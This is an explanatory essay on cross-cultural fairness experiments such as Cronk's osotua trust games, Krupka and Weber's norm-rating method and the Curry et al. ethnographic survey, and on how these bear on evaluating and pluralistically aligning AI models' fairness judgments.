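The Orma named the public goods game after their levy without prompting. Other researchers have supplied a local frame themselves to see how much it changes play. *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game* (Cronk, 2007) reports 50 trust games played by Maasai men in Kenya. In each game, Cronk multiplied whatever the first player sent, and the second player then decided how much to return. The Maasai use the word *osotua* for a gift-giving relationship based on need, obligation, respect and restraint. Half the games had no deliberate frame, and the other half began with one extra sentence, "This is an osotua game."

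Both players sent less after hearing the sentence about osotua, though an outsider might expect talk of gifts to make people more generous. The first player also expected less in return, and players who received more tended to send less back. These results make sense if an osotua partner gives what the other needs and doesn't treat the gift as an investment. The men probably took the sentence as a sign of which rules applied, but a researcher who saw only the amounts might conclude that it had made them less trusting.

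Carolyn Lesorogol made a similar change with the Samburu, also in Kenya. When she presented a dictator game as sharing meat, for which the Samburu have definite customs, players divided differently than in the usual version with money. In Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, people fish and herd in collectives that go back to Soviet times. Gerkey's *Cooperation in context* (2013) reports that contributions to a public goods game there were much higher than elsewhere. When the instructions referred to the collectives, the relationship between players' contributions and their expectations changed.

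Students also respond to framing. In experiments that Henrich and colleagues cite, students contributed less to a common fund when the game was about a joint investment than when it was about a social event, even with identical payoffs. Some cues work only in some places. Reducing anonymity made Chinese students much more cooperative but did not change how Canadian students behaved.

A sentence can change how people play, but Henrich and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the 15 societies differed only in what the game reminded them of. The first is the size of the differences. Among students, describing the ultimatum game as a seller naming a price changes the average offer by about 10% of the stake, and multiplying the stakes by as much as 25 changes it by 1% or 2%. Average offers across the 15 societies ranged over 32 percentage points, even though the fieldworkers did not intend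 to suggest a price or a contest.

Their other answer is that the frame may be part of culture. People in one place may be more fair-minded in general, or they may match the game to the most similar situation in their own lives and follow its rules. The Orma results fit the second account, because wealth mattered only in the game that resembled the levy. But in the six societies that played both games, those with higher ultimatum offers also tended to contribute more to the common fund (correlation 0.79). This is weak evidence for a more general disposition, because the sample is so small.

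The second account is less of a problem for measuring norms than it sounds, because a Maasai player who sends little to an osotua partner is following a norm very closely. But we would be wrong to treat the amount as a measure of how fair the Maasai are without knowing which norm produced it.

### Giving when one could also take

The usual dictator game allows only gifts. A player with $10 who wants to seem decent can hand over a dollar or two, and the stingiest option is to keep everything. In 2007, the economist John List let some dictators also take money from the other player, and fewer of them gave anything. If people gave because they wanted the other player to have more, the new option shouldn't have changed their behavior, since they were free to ignore it.

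A likely explanation is that people judge an action by comparing it with the alternatives. Giving nothing is the meanest choice in the ordinary game, but it looks restrained when a player could have taken the other player's money. If so, List's players did care about a norm, but it was closer to avoiding the meanest behavior than to sharing what they had.

The source of the money also matters, as the table of dictator games shows. People gave the charity an average of €2.24 from money they had been given and €1.34 from money they had earned, though different people played the two versions. Archambault, Kalenscher and De Laat (2019) had Maasai herders divide six resources from their daily lives, and found that sharing depended on the resource, on how close the recipient was, and on the combination of the two.

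Henrich and colleagues concede that the dictator game is sensitive to details of this kind. They call it a weak situation because no risk of refusal constrains the offers. That risk makes offers in the ultimatum game more stable but also harder to interpret, since they may reflect fear of refusal rather than fairness. It is difficult to design a game that avoids both this ambiguity and sensitivity to small changes in the options.

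Using spectators removes the fear of refusal but not the sensitivity to options, as Telle and Tjøtta found.

### Strangers among neighbours

Most people in a small-scale society deal every day with relatives and neighbours who remember what they did, so an anonymous partner they will never identify is unfamiliar. In 2006 the evolutionary researchers Edward Hagen and Peter Hammerstein objected that players may respond to these games with habits suited to ordinary life, where others usually find out what they did and usually deal with them again. A generous offer may then reflect a player's concern for his reputation, even though no reputation is at stake in the game.

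The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued in another commentary on the 2005 paper that no experiment can remove such motives, because players care what their choices reveal about their own character. When he instructed people to do nothing but maximize their winnings in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, some cooperated at their own expense and told him, "I'm just the kind of person who does that."

A partner's identity can affect how people play economic games. Etang, Fielding and Knowles (2011), in *Does Trust Extend beyond the Village*, ran a trust game in rural Cameroon and told players whether their partner came from their own village or another one. Players sent significantly more to fellow villagers. When a game doesn't identify the partner, each player has to imagine one, and people in different societies may imagine different partners.

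Henrich and colleagues checked whether players were trying to please a researcher they knew. If so, groups whose researcher had spent longer in the field should have played differently, but the team found no such pattern. Confusion about the game doesn't seem to explain much of the players' behavior either. Mapuche players who understood the game better made about the same offers as the rest. Among the Hadza, understanding made no difference to men's offers, though women who grasped the game sooner offered more.

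The main defence of the games is that anonymity keeps out the rules for kin and friends, so whatever people still give must have some other source. Gurven and Winking suggest, much as the market account does, that this source may be rules of politeness between strangers, which a village of relatives can do without. That could explain why people in several subsistence societies played more selfishly than people in industrial ones, even though their lives involve much more face-to-face cooperation. If so, the standard games measure how people treat strangers when money is involved, which is only a small part of fairness for many of the players.

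### When instruments disagree

Comparing people's choices in an economic game with a second measure can show whether the game measures what it is meant to. Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, compared paid choices with survey answers from 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. The students came to a laboratory twice, a week apart, and answered more than 100 questions. Some were hypothetical versions of the paid tasks, such as what they would do with a sum of money. Others asked the students to describe themselves, such as how willing they were to take risks.

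Hypothetical choices matched paid ones most closely in every country. Self-descriptions were also related to paid choices, but statistical analysis of the answers always grouped them separately. Paid choices better captured differences between countries, such as levels of corruption and development, while survey answers better predicted differences between individuals, such as who smokes. *Measuring Economic Preferences with Surveys and Behavioral Experiments* (2025), an earlier version of the study covering three of the countries, found that paid choices were only weakly related to people's reports of their own lives. Those reports were also survey answers, which gave the survey an advantage in predicting them.

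The agreement was relatively poor in most countries for negative reciprocity, the willingness to punish unfair treatment. The researchers measured it with real money, using the smallest ultimatum offer that a student would accept and a game in which students could pay to punish. In the large test of virtual respondents, AI models did badly at predicting differences between countries in this trait. But that test compared the models with what people say about punishing, so it doesn't measure how well they would predict actual punishment.

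On the other hand, students, at least, apparently make much the same choices whether the money is imaginary or real. This is mildly reassuring for tests of AI models, whose choices all involve imaginary money.

China is the clearest case of experiments and surveys giving different results. In the 60-country experiment, Chinese spectators accepted nearly as much inequality after a lottery as after a contest of performance, which looks like indifference to merit. But *Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban, 2025) describes a large survey in which people in China, like Americans, called hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck. They also supported government redistribution about as strongly as Germans did, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for inequality.

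Belguise, Huang and Mo (2023), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats*, suspected that many Chinese spectators don't like to interfere. In the 60-country design the winner starts with everything, so leaving the split unchanged could mean either reluctance to interfere or approval of extreme inequality. The researchers therefore showed students at elite universities in China and France either a 12–0 or a 7–5 split between two real workers, which the students could change. Someone who wants the winner to have nearly everything should make the 7–5 split more unequal, while someone who is reluctant to act should leave either split as it is.

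Chinese students left the starting split alone more often than French students in both cases. Among students who changed the split, the Chinese distinguished clearly between luck and merit, and they redistributed about as much as the French when it started at 12–0. Reluctance to change the split was most common among the children of workers and farmers, and absent among students whose families had closer ties to private business. Belguise and colleagues think the reluctant students felt that such decisions weren't theirs to make.

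This explanation is plausible, but the comparison among those who made a change needs caution because it excludes anyone who left the split alone on principle, and these are the people whose views are in question. Elite students may also differ from the Chinese public. The better evidence is how often Chinese students kept the 7–5 split, which a love of inequality can't explain. They were also more willing to change 12–0 than 7–5, so they noticed the unfairness and weighed it against their reluctance to change the split.

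The three findings can all be true. A person may think a lottery winner doesn't deserve $6 and still feel it isn't their place to take it away. A survey records this person's opinion of the inequality, while a spectator task also reflects their willingness to act on it. Someone who scores an AI model against Chinese answers has to decide which of these measures the model should match.

### Asking for the norm directly

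One way to learn a group's norm is to ask people what it is, but they may give their own opinion or say whatever sounds good. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber designed a method that pays people for describing what others think. Each participant reads about a situation and rates every possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenter then picks an action, and participants earn a bonus if their rating of it matches the most common rating in their group.

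A participant who privately thinks that keeping everything is fine, but knows that her neighbours disapprove, earns more by reporting the disapproval. The payment turns the question into a guess about a shared judgment, which is close to what a norm is. The spread of the ratings is informative as well. Suppose that people in two invented villages, Hillside and Riverbank, usually give away $25 of a $100 windfall, and that 100 residents of each rate this gift:

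| Rating of a $25 gift | Hillside | Riverbank |
|---|---|---|
| Very inappropriate | 10 | 25 |
| Somewhat inappropriate | 72 | 27 |
| Somewhat appropriate | 13 | 24 |
| Very appropriate | 5 | 24 |

Hillside has a norm that most of its people break. Riverbank has no agreed view of such a gift, so there is no norm about it for a model to match. A dictator game would give the same average in both places, so it would not show the difference.

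The method also helps explain List's result. Krupka and Weber had people rate choices in an ordinary dictator game and in a version where both players start with equal sums and one may take from the other. The same final division got worse ratings when a player reached it by taking. The norm applied to the action as well as the outcome, which is why adding an option can change people's behaviour without changing their principles.

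The technique has its own weaknesses. Participants are paid to agree, so they may settle on any answer that seems obvious, such as the law, a religious teaching or what the researcher appears to want. A minority's norm doesn't show up in the ratings if its members know they are outnumbered. The ratings also don't show whether anyone would enforce the norm, so a punishment game is still useful for testing that. The researcher also has to choose which group's answers count.

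Gurven, Zanolini and Schniter (2008), in *Culture Sometimes Matters*, found that dictator game offers differed between Tsimane villages and that residents recognized these patterns. Gurven et al. concluded that the offers probably reflected local expectations more than stable norms of fairness. People who know how others in their village play could presumably also say what those others approve of, and the two answers might differ.

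### What a result permits one to say about a model

Suppose a developer announces that its model forecasts the ultimatum offers of Tsimane villagers to within three points. If the model hasn't memorized the published figures, it can predict how much Tsimane adults offer an unidentified partner from a researcher's money. This doesn't show that the model can identify what the Tsimane think is fair, since the offers may partly reflect caution. The developer also can't promise an aid agency that the model will predict who turns up to dig a well, because even the villagers' own offers couldn't predict that.

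A model's choices when it plays for itself are even weaker evidence of its fairness judgments, because they depend on how it interprets the game, as people's choices do. GPT-5 mini offered almost nothing in the ultimatum game because it treated the game as a textbook problem, and it may not advise two sisters dividing an inheritance the same way. Before describing a model as generous or selfish, an evaluator should therefore present the same division as a windfall, as earned money and with an option to take from the other player. The model's answers should change where people's answers change, and in the same direction.

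Cronk's experiment would make a good test of this. A model that forecasts how much Maasai men transfer in a trust game should lower its forecast after reading that the game was introduced as an osotua game. A model that has learned only that osotua involves gifts will probably raise it.

When a model acts as a judge, the starting split belongs in the report of the result. A model that leaves a lottery winner with $6 may accept luck as a source of inequality, or it may tend to leave existing splits alone. Running the task from both 12–0 and 7–5 would help distinguish these explanations. To claim that a model knows a society's fairness norm, an evaluator would need that society's own ratings of what is appropriate. The first 15-society project recorded offers and refusals instead, so an evaluator would have to go back to the Machiguenga or the Hadza to collect those ratings.

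## When would shared norms count as a moral consensus?

If researchers went back to the Machiguenga, the Hadza and every other group in the field data, collected fairness ratings, and solved every measurement problem, they would know what each society considers fair. A developer might then want a model to judge by whatever the societies agree on. Whether that makes sense depends on what kind of agreement the researchers found, and on whether agreement can justify a norm at all.

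### Four kinds of agreement

Two fishing villages could agree about sharing in any of these ways:

| What they share | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | People in both villages hand over half of a windfall | Choices in games or daily life |
| Judgment | Onlookers in both villages say that half is right | Spectator decisions or ratings of appropriateness |
| Principle | Both reward whoever took the risk, which means the diver in one village and the boat's owner in the other | Several versions of a case that separate the possible reasons |
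| Considered view | People still agree after hearing objections and imagining themselves on the losing side | Answers from before and after discussion |

The spectator task gives some evidence about principles as well as judgments, because the experimenters varied the source of the $6. Almås and colleagues mainly found disagreement about luck in this task.

People who disagree in this way could still share a principle. For example, those who let a lottery winner keep the money may think that fate rewards the deserving. The spectators' choices alone don't show whether they think this.

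Agreement that people reach after reflection probably matters most for morality, since people often drop a view once they learn a new fact or see the case from the other side. The field data can't show this kind of agreement because researchers recorded people's answers but didn't have them argue about the case and decide again.

### Seven values in sixty societies

Some anthropologists think a common morality already exists. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of cooperation that recur wherever people live together. Their theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

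To test this, they searched an archive of ethnographies for descriptions of morality in 60 societies (not the 60 countries of the spectator experiment). Two of the three authors and an independent coder, who did not know the hypothesis, read the relevant paragraphs and recorded whether people there regarded each behaviour as good or bad. Of 962 observations, 961 were positive. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admire open stealing because it shows dominance. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk were described as approving of respect for property.

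This is impressive evidence that no society in the sample despises cooperation, but the evidence on fairness is thin. Respect for property turned up in 54 of the societies and fairness in only nine, based on 17 paragraphs. The coders also disagreed about what counted as fairness. Their initial agreement was 0.14, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The independent coder had included any kind of sharing, while the authors wanted only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute.

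Curry and colleagues reply that a lack of evidence for this narrow kind of fairness doesn't show that people don't value it. Ethnographers weren't looking for it, they argue, and did record plenty of praise for generosity. That is reasonable, but more ethnographic paragraphs wouldn't help much with the lottery, because the coding rules count equal shares and shares in proportion to effort as the same value. An egalitarian and a meritocrat would both count as approving of fairness. A model could learn from this study that people everywhere value fair division without learning who should get the $6.

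The study also couldn't measure how strongly people held each value or which value took priority when two conflicted. It seemed to the authors that societies ranked the values differently, with some putting family ahead of group and others doing the reverse.

Critics pressed these points in comments printed with the paper. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more rated a three-to-one split as fairer, while the partner preferred an equal one. Curry and colleagues answered that their theory predicts this, since people will favour whichever cooperative arrangement benefits them most. That reply keeps the theory consistent with the result but makes it less useful to a judge, who has to choose between two people who each sincerely appeal to fairness.

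The philosopher David Wong doubted that any framework gives uniquely correct answers when values conflict. Even within Confucianism, people who valued both family and justice disagreed about which came first. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, but Xunzi later taught that a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

The psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would count as evidence against Curry and colleagues' theory, since some utilitarians deny any special duty to family and anarchists reject deference. Curry and colleagues replied that such people are outliers and that their survey had found no society with such views. That reply is enough if the theory describes what most people believe, but defending it as a theory of what is right would require an argument against the utilitarians.

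### If fairness depends on the society

Curry and colleagues say their results do not support the more extreme versions of moral relativism. One of the two claims that go by that name is that moral rules differ widely between societies. John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every moral principle was held in contempt somewhere, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz has more recently argued that moral universals are hard to find. The ethnographic survey is evidence against this claim, at least for very general values.

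The other claim is that what is right depends only on a society's own norms. On this view, letting the lottery winner keep the $6 could be right in Delhi and wrong in Oslo, without people in either city being mistaken. Relativists see this as a safeguard against powerful societies passing off their customs as universal truths. Their worry applies well to AI, because a handful of companies in a few countries supply models to more than a billion people.

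Under relativism, a model would have to know which society's norms apply. A user in Delhi belongs to a country, a city, a family and perhaps a profession and a religion, whose norms may conflict. Relativism also makes it hard to understand reformers, because anyone who says that her own society's norm is unfair would be wrong by definition until enough of her neighbours agreed. Wong prefers a position between relativism and universalism, in which more than one way of ranking values can be adequate, but not every way is.

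### A norm that everyone shares

Curry and colleagues quote David Hume in support of universal moral feelings. Hume also warned that statements about what *is* the case cannot by themselves establish what *ought* to be. "Nearly everyone here splits a windfall equally" implies "you ought to split it" only with an extra premise, such as "people ought to do what their neighbours approve of."

That premise is sometimes plausible. If everyone in an office expects the person with a birthday to bring the cake, the expectation itself gives that person a reason to bring one. The premise is much less plausible when a norm puts some people at a permanent disadvantage.

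In a hypothetical village, when a man dies, his brothers take his land and his widow gets nothing. Researchers ask 100 residents, half of them women, to rate this arrangement, and 95 call it appropriate. By the usual test, the village has a very clear norm. A widow then asks a chatbot whether what happened to her was fair.

A model's answer of "yes, because almost everyone in your village thinks so" would present a fact about people's opinions as a justification. The ratings may not show what the women think, because the standard method pays participants for predicting the most common answer and some field samples were mostly men.

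Curry and colleagues counted a society as respecting property regardless of its rules about who could own what, and they mention that in some places people could own other people. Their coding rules also count favouring one's own group as a form of cooperation, and define theft as stealing "from your group at least". A value can therefore be nearly universal and still leave slaves and outsiders unprotected, though these coding choices are not a flaw in a study of what people approve of.

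A defender of local norms can reply that outsiders have often done harm by overriding them, and that a model trained largely on text from rich countries is poorly equipped to judge which customs are unjust. This is a good reason for a model's judgments to be tentative, but it is a moral argument about power and error that no survey could establish. The village's ratings would still help the widow judge how much opposition she would face if she claimed the land.

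### Agreement for different reasons

In what the political philosopher John Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*, people with different religions and philosophies support the same basic political principles, each for their own reasons. They don't have to share a whole morality. A Catholic might defend religious freedom because faith must be voluntary, and an atheist because the state has no authority over belief. Rawls set out the idea most fully in *Political Liberalism* (1993).

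Rawls distinguished a moral consensus from a truce, which each side keeps only until it is strong enough to break the agreement. In Ken Binmore's village of selfish people, offers stay generous only because people might refuse low ones, so the village has something like a truce.

Different views of fairness overlap on particular cases. Egalitarians and meritocrats both favor splitting a lottery prize equally, for different reasons, but they disagree about how to divide the prize from a performance contest. A model trained only on lotteries could wrongly treat this agreement as a shared principle and equalize everything.

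Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus doesn't transfer easily to small prizes, because he meant it for constitutions and basic rights. He also counted only "reasonable" doctrines, whose followers are willing to live with others on fair terms. Deciding which doctrines are reasonable takes moral judgment, so a poll alone couldn't establish that such a consensus exists.

### A view from everywhere?

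Rawls is better known for the original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice for a society without knowing who they will be in it. Critics have long doubted that anyone can set aside their own identity so completely. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a language model might approach this impartiality by drawing on many identities instead. It has no class, sex or nationality of its own, but it has learned from text by and about people of many kinds. Neuman calls the result a "view from everywhere".

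The paper offers a set of tests but reports no results, although its abstract describes data comparing human judgments with those of models before and after fine-tuning. In one test, the model chooses a policy with no assigned identity, then as a rich or poor person, then without knowing which person it will be. In another, it divides resources among invented groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves. If its decision changes when the groups are given familiar racial or religious names but their circumstances stay the same, it is responding to the names.

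Neuman cautions that a model might recommend redistribution because it gives priority to the worst off, adds up everyone's welfare, repeats progressive policy writing or favours whatever sounds equitable. The training text doesn't represent all people equally, and training on human ratings can create an appearance of consensus. Including neglected groups would help, but somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each one. Neuman also insists that a principle can be widely shared without being just, and that asking a model what a community would say doesn't replace consulting the community.

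Models' offers in the ultimatum game vary widely, which is another reason to doubt that their training gives them a single view of fairness. However, those models were playing the game rather than judging whether offers were fair.

A model's answers can also agree across countries because it lacks information about how those countries differ. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared older models' moral ratings for different countries with survey results and found that the models understated the differences between countries. On sex before marriage, the variance between countries was 0.219 in the World Values Survey and 0.008 in the answers of GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. GPT-2 Large also rated it as acceptable on average, while the surveyed countries leaned towards rating it as unacceptable. Current models encode far more knowledge, but the same check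 would be worth running on any model whose answers seem to show a global consensus.

### Three ways to represent disagreement

If people disagree and no survey can settle who is right, a developer might want the model to represent the disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to do this.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.) It would answer the lottery question with the case for splitting the $6 and the case for leaving it with the winner. A *steerable* model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user or developer selects, such as a meritocratic one. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so if 70% of a country would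 split the money, 70% of the model's answers are "split".

Sorensen and colleagues see problems with all three approaches. An Overton-pluralistic model may give a fringe view the same space as a well-supported one, though stating how much support each has could reduce this risk. Steering a model by broad categories risks stereotyping, which occurred when researchers asked models to answer as members of named societies. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and it is not obvious which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

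The widow's case shows why the definition of "reasonable" matters. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The village's inheritance rule easily meets this definition. Sorensen and colleagues also allow developers to add restrictions, for safety for example, and a developer could use one to exclude the rule. But the moral judgment would then lie in the restriction, which can't be justified by counting opinions.

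Current chatbots are probably closest to Overton pluralism, since their longer answers often include a few perspectives, as Ziems and colleagues note. Developers can also train for it directly, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method meant to work even for a single small model. Chatbots are further from distributional pluralism, and Sorensen and colleagues present evidence that standard training may reduce it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in dilemmas about driverless cars, where people were divided but larger models almost always chose the outcomes that people tended to favour.

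### A lottery prize in Oslo and Delhi

Two workers do the same job, and a lottery gives one of them $6 and the other nothing. A manager in Oslo asks a chatbot whether to split the money, and a manager in Delhi asks the same about two workers there. Suppose that 80% of people in Oslo and 40% of people in Delhi would split it, and the rest would leave it with the winner. These numbers are invented, but the real results for Norway and India differ in the same direction.

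The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen resident would agree with the model's verdict under each policy.

| Policy | What an evaluation would reward | Oslo | Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always split | The same verdict in both cities | 80% | 40% |
| Follow the local majority | The most common local choice | 80% | 60% |
| Answer in local proportions | The local spread of choices | 68% | 52% |
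| Explain the disagreement | Each reasonable view, with its reasons and level of support | – | – |

Averaged over the two cities, answering in local proportions gets no more agreement than always splitting. In Oslo, the model outputs "split" 80% of the time, which 80% of people agree with, and "leave it" 20% of the time, which 20% agree with, so the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This policy also treats identical workers differently at random, which amounts to a second lottery. Matching the spread of opinion makes sense when the model is predicting people's answers, but when it is judging what is fair, each verdict needs a reason.

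If an evaluator scores models by how often they agree with local people, following the local majority must score highest, because no other policy can produce more agreement. The evaluator has therefore already decided, perhaps without noticing, that the majority should rule. Every time someone from the 40% in Delhi who would split the money asks, this policy overrules them. It also fails if one of the workers lives in Oslo and the other in Delhi, since the two managers would get opposite rulings on the same $6.

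A single answer for everyone avoids that contradiction, but it needs a defence from outside the field data, which show only how many users will object. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) warns that pushing models towards one normative answer may suppress the trade-offs that different cultures make. This worry is reasonable for lottery prizes but less persuasive for basic protections. For example, a model ought to give the same answer in both cities about whether an employer may withhold a worker's wages because she is a woman.

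An evaluation of single answers should also test the reasons behind them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one of the organizational settings it studied, models with about equal accuracy could differ greatly in how well their decision process matched the organization's. In a fairness test, a model that splits a prize because the winner was chosen by luck should let the better worker keep more when a contest decides the winner, while a model that opposes all inequality should still split it equally.

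To score a model's account of the disagreement, an evaluator needs a list of reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest measuring precision, the share of the model's answers that are on the list, and recall, the share of the list the model covers. Suppose the list contains splitting the money, leaving it and moving part of it. A model that mentions splitting it, leaving it and giving the loser all $6 scores two thirds on both. The evaluator can also check whether the model correctly reports that splitting is more popular in Oslo than in Delhi.

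For a manager who will make the decision herself, this seems the best of the four policies. It uses survey data for what they can show, and it lets the model add a recommendation with its reasons. But if an AI agent runs the payroll, an explanation isn't enough, because the agent has to decide what to do with the $6. The best time to ask the workers which rule they accept is before the draw, when neither knows who will win.

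### Do people want an AI to follow the same norms?

All these policies assume that a norm for human dividers also applies to an AI. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) tested this assumption in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, using Krupka and Weber's rating method with 2,658 people from representative British and American samples.

In the first experiment, 1,153 Britons rated how appropriate each of the eleven ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game was. Half read that a person had chosen the split, and the others read that the person had delegated the choice to a language model. Both groups rated an equal split most appropriate, but those who read about the model gave eight of the eleven splits lower ratings. Even the equal split was rated about 0.2 points lower on a scale from −1 to 1. The drop in ratings was larger for splits that favoured the person who had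 delegated than for those that favoured the recipient.

In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans gave their views on refusing offers in an ultimatum game. They thought it more acceptable for a person to refuse an offer from an AI than the same offer from a human, but this difference was clear only for offers above half. They objected no more to an AI refusing an offer on someone's behalf than to a person doing so. People in these two countries therefore seem willing to let an AI enforce a fairness norm but less comfortable with it dividing the money, so a model could disappoint them even if it copied the human norm exactly.

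The AI in those experiments acted for one of the parties, and people may feel differently about an impartial one. Damiano Paoli of the University of Bologna registered a trial of this, *Human Oversight and Aversion to AI Redistributive Decisions* (2025), in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of planned economic experiments. Human and AI spectators redistribute workers' earnings after either a lottery or a performance contest. A week later, 300 Americans review such decisions, knowing whether a human or an AI made each one but not whether luck or merit caused the inequality. They can pay a small fee to find out and change the division. Paoli originally planned to use ChatGPT-5 as the AI spectator but switched to ChatGPT-4.1 the day before the reviews were due to begin (AEA RCT Registry, 2025).

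The reviewers were no more likely to overrule the AI than to overrule a human. According to Paoli, in *Working Papers*, their decision depended on how unfair they expected the result to be if they did nothing. Paoli points out that people who give an AI no extra scrutiny may miss its mistakes. An earlier study of redistribution, covered in Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*, found that people preferred to have an AI decide but were happier with decisions made by humans, which suggests that people can accept an AI as judge without being satisfied with its rulings.

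Paoli has since registered a follow-up study, *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), but plans to collect the data in August and September 2026 and has not yet published results. Reviewers in this version know whether luck or merit caused the inequality, so they can tell whether a decision violates their own idea of fairness. Paoli also plans to report how 300 AI agents and 300 people divide the money in each case, which would show directly whether the AI treats a lottery winner differently from a better worker. All the people are American, so the comparison won't extend to Delhi.
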